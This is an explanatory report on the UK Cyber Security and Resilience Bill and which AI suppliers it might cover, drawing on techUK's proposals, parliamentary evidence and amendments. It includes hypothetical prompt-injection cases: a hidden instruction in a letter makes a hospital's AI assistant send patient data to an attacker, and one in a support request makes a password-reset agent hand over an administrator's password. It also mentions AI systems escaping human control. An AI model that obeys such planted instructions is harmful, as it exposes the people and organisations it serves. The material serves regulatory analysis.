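The Code is voluntary, but some AI suppliers may soon have legal duties on cyber security. On 12 November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill). It amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which require certain organisations to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. According to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, these organisations include operators of essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers.

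A hospital may therefore have duties that the company running its computers does not. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records evidence to the Commons committee on the Bill from David Cook, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, who said that criminals look for one organisation through which they can reach many others. The Bill extends the rules to managed service providers, data centres and "designated critical suppliers". The security company NCC Group calculated that, even with these additions, the rules would cover only 0.1% of the private sector.

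### Which AI companies the Bill could cover

As introduced, the Bill had no category for AI, so an AI company's duties would depend on what it does for its customers.

A managed service provider connects to a customer's systems to manage its IT on an ongoing basis. The Bill gives support, monitoring and "active administration" as examples. Small providers are exempt. Stuart McKean, chairman of the small provider Nine23, told the committee that only 11% of the UK's roughly 12,500 providers were large enough to be covered, but that this 11% earned about 85% of the revenue.

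Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to install updates on a bank's computers. The company probably counts as a managed service provider because it has continuous access to the bank's systems. A developer whose model only answers questions sent over the internet probably does not, because the developer has no access to the customer's network.

In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2026), Matt Houlihan of the network equipment company Cisco broadly supported the definition but asked how far "active administration" covers AI-enabled services. He hoped guidance from the Information Commissioner would settle such questions. The wording he quoted depends on ongoing management and access, not on whether a person does the work, which suggests the bank's supplier would still have the duties if it replaced its technicians with an AI agent.

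An AI company could come under the Bill because it operates its own data centre. If it also sells computing capacity, it may already have duties as a cloud provider.

Developers with neither could still become designated critical suppliers. A regulator can designate a company that supplies an essential service if disruption would be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life in any part of the UK. Small companies can be designated too. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said these provisions were meant to bring in smaller providers. If several water companies relied on one developer's model to control their treatment plants, for example, a regulator would have good reason to consider designating that developer.

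### What techUK wanted changed

techUK set out its position in techUK's *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Its head of cyber resilience, Jill Broom, also gave evidence on 3 February. Neither the briefing nor Broom discussed AI, so any application of their arguments to AI suppliers is an inference.

techUK welcomed the Bill's aim but thought it left too much to secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Companies could face fines of up to 4% of global revenue for failing to take "appropriate and proportionate measures", without knowing what those were. It was also unclear whether the duties applied to a whole company or only to the service in question.

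#### Managed services and critical suppliers

The briefing called the definition of managed service providers too broad because it could include "virtually any IT-based service". Broom, however, said in evidence that some members were content with the definition and others were not.

techUK wanted to separate core services, such as outsourcing, cloud and software delivered online, from ordinary product support. This might not help AI companies much. An AI assistant sold as an online service looks like a core service on techUK's list, even if it never connects to the customer's systems. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed a clearer test in the Lords. His amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would exclude advice, software support and help desks that do not involve administrative control of the customer's systems. Under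 that test, the agent updating the bank's computers stays in and a chatbot that only gives advice is out.

techUK asked for public criteria for designating critical suppliers, so that companies could prepare for designation or change their business to avoid it. It also wanted regulators to designate only suppliers that matter to a whole sector or the wider economy, not just to a single operator. In its briefing, techUK gave suppliers of security software as an example of those that should not count, because a failure of the software "doesn't take down the customer's network or systems". This was a poor example, because in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals.

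Applied to AI, techUK's test would cover a model that many water companies use but probably not one that controls a single company's pumps, even though that model's failure could leave a city without water. techUK expected customers to manage such risks themselves, which is reasonable if the company can switch the model off and run the pumps by hand.

#### Regulators and ministers

techUK said that a company selling the same service to several sectors could answer to as many as 14 regulators. It wanted one regulator to take the lead and a single portal for reporting incidents. An AI developer with customers in health, energy and transport would benefit from both, and the government might too. Ian Levy, Amazon's vice-president of security and a former technical director of the NCSC, told the committee that the UK has five to seven reporting portals that record incidents differently, which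 makes it hard to see the overall threat. techUK added that a single portal would have to be secure, since it would hold details of many companies' weaknesses.

Before issuing a code of practice under the Bill, a minister must consult "such persons as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". For both these codes and regulators' guidance, techUK wanted at least a consultation open to every company offering services under the regulators concerned. An AI developer that no regulator had yet designated might not qualify to take part. Lord Clement-Jones's version is better on this point because it is open to anyone, and it sets a minimum of eight weeks except in urgent cases.

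The Bill would also let ministers direct regulators and companies to act against threats to national security, for instance by isolating a high-risk system. techUK argued that "national security" was too flexible a term to limit this power and asked for objective wording and independent oversight. Houlihan suggested following an Australian law under which the government steps in only if a company is unwilling or unable to act. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported that ministers instead sought more power, through late amendments that would let them restrict risky technology suppliers.

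Broom also asked for financial help, such as tax credits, for small companies. The briefing suggested making boards legally accountable for cyber resilience, but when an MP asked Broom about a statutory duty for a board member, she said techUK needed to test the idea with its members.

### Presumption of conformity

techUK's most detailed proposal concerned how companies could show that they comply. Under its amendment, a minister or regulator could designate a national or international standard, in full or with restrictions. If a service met the standard, the regulator would have to presume that it also met the Bill's security duty. This is a presumption of conformity. Companies could still use another method, but would then have to convince the regulator that it was good enough.

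techUK particularly wanted ISO/IEC 27001, in line with its members' preference for existing standards in 2024. Independent certifiers already check companies against it under a common international system. techUK said Belgium already accepted it as a basis for presuming compliance with NIS2, the EU's equivalent law.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant from a certified supplier. Certification would give the supplier a simpler way to show compliance, because the regulator would begin by presuming that its security was adequate. Then a hidden instruction in a letter makes the assistant send patient data to an attacker, and the regulator finds that the supplier had never considered prompt injection. The regulator could use this evidence to rebut the presumption and take action.

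The text of techUK's amendment does not say how a regulator would rebut the presumption. Only the accompanying note says that a regulator could. Under Lord Clement-Jones's clause, the test for rebutting it is whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the company has not met its duty. The clause also names a second standard, the UK's Cyber Essentials Plus scheme, and applies the presumption only to systems that the standard covers in each case. That limit would matter for AI because a company chooses what its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers, and might include its offices and customer database but leave out the AI model.

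Even a certificate that covers the model is weak evidence of defences against AI-specific attacks, because the company identifies its own risks. A regulator could reduce this problem by designating EN 304 223, the ETSI standard based on the Code, for AI services. techUK did not propose this, but its amendment would allow it. Regulators would first need an agreed way to assess conformity, which ETSI was still working on in early 2026.

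### When a company has to report

A managed service provider would have to send the regulator an initial report within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours. techUK was unsure when the 72 hours begin.

A provider that learns of an incident at 09:00 on Monday must send its initial report by 09:00 on Tuesday on either reading. If the 72 hours begin when the provider learns of the incident, the full report is due by 09:00 on Thursday. If they begin when it sends the initial report, the full report is due by noon on Thursday after an initial report at noon on Monday, or by 09:00 on Friday after one at 09:00 on Tuesday.

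The Bill's text supports a deadline of 09:00 on Thursday. The 24 hours run from when the provider "is first aware" of the incident and the 72 hours from "that time", and the text mentions no other starting point. Under the other reading, companies would also benefit from waiting. A provider that plans for Thursday morning meets the deadline under both readings, so the practical risk is small, although a few extra words in the Bill would remove it.

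techUK had a more important objection to what companies must report. The Bill extends the definition of an incident to events "capable of having" a harmful effect, and techUK warned that any phishing email might qualify. But meeting the definition is not enough to trigger a report. By techUK's own account, the Bill's reporting threshold is an incident "likely to have a significant impact", which few phishing emails are. The concern is more justified for data centres, where the definition includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing those words in the Lords.

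techUK wanted a stricter threshold. Most of its members supported the proposal, and some wanted an even tighter one. Companies would report an incident only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- It interrupts the service for longer than a set time and affects a material share of customers or a critical customer, or is highly likely to.
- Someone gains persistent or escalated access to the company's core systems, or steals or destroys sensitive data. Activity without material business impact or a high risk of disruption does not count.
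- It defeats a core security control and creates an "imminent and measurable high risk" of material business impact.

#### A compromised AI agent

Suppose a managed service provider uses an AI agent to reset passwords for a water company. An attacker hides an instruction in a support request, and the agent gives the attacker an administrator's password. The attack does not affect the water supply.

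Under techUK's proposal, the provider would have to report this as an interruption only if one was highly likely. The condition on access refers to the regulated company's own systems, but the attacker is inside the water company's. The provider could argue that nobody had broken into its network and that no security control had failed, since the agent was allowed to reset passwords. A regulator might answer that the attacker controlled the agent, and that a stolen administrator's password is plainly an imminent risk. The water company would have its own reporting duties, but the provider may be the only one that knows what happened.

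The incident becomes clearly reportable if the attacker uses the password to copy sensitive customer records, but there is nothing to report if the provider notices the hidden instruction before the agent acts on it. techUK's threshold would therefore spare regulators many trivial reports, but it could be unclear whether a serious compromise must be reported in its early stages, when a warning to other customers would be most useful. Adding customers' systems to the condition on access would largely solve this.

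In September, Howse (2026) wrote in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had instead widened the information companies must consider when deciding whether to report.

### Whether to write AI into the Bill

techUK (2026) lists Cisco, Darktrace and Amazon Web Services among the members that gave evidence, but they spoke for themselves. Ben Lyons of Darktrace, which uses AI for cyber security, thought it sensible not to discuss AI in depth in the Bill itself, because a code of practice could change with the technology. He pointed out that ChatGPT did not exist when the government first consulted on the measures behind the Bill. Levy also advised against defining specific technologies in the Bill, and expected AI to affect resilience in ways that people did not yet foresee.

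Both companies would have to comply with the rules, so they have an interest in keeping them flexible. Their argument about outdated definitions is still good. But because the rules don't mention AI, suppliers have to work out their position from general terms, which is how Houlihan's question about "active administration" arose.

Several parliamentarians wanted the Bill to include AI. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of digital services, alongside search engines. This was a probing amendment, meant to make the government explain its position, and she used it to ask whether the Bill covered large language models and chatbots. If adopted, it could have brought chatbot providers under the NIS Regulations without a regulator having to designate them.

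Lord Clement-Jones wanted ministers to have a last-resort power to shut down data centres and widely used AI systems. His proposal resembled an earlier Commons amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Under the Lords version, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Companies would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it, and failure to do so could be punished by up to two years in prison. The power would be hard to use against a model running on servers in another country, because closing a British data centre would not stop it.

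In September the minister refused to write AI into the Bill and cited the voluntary Code. This was a weak answer to a proposal for emergencies, because companies can legally ignore the Code. But the government was already reconsidering. Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

### The government's own AI clause

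In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with AI cyber risks and with AI systems that escape human control. He mentioned reporting near misses, reducing AI risks across organisations and learning from incidents. If near misses became reportable, the provider in the earlier example might have to report the hidden instruction even though it had stopped the attack, whereas techUK's threshold would exclude such a case.

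A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) described much broader powers in a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. According to Smith, the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, make developers test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer anywhere in the world could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. The two descriptions are compatible, because investigators may need a developer's records and tests to understand an incident. But a developer that publishes a model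 for anyone to download may not know that an energy company uses it, and could do little to fix the company's copy.

Smith also feared that regulation would delay Britain's access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre found that 7% of new models reached the UK later than the US or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. These delays happened before the clause existed, so they do not show what effect it would have.

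The secondary legislation would determine much of the clause's effect, including which developers have to provide information and what tests they have to run. In February, techUK criticised the Bill as a whole, saying that companies cannot judge their duties until ministers write the details. The same criticism would apply to this clause.

The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and then went to the Lords. Martin (2026), in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. The next major vote was due on 24 November, when the Lords' amendments would be back before the Commons.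 The Bill can become law only after both Houses agree on the text and it receives royal assent.
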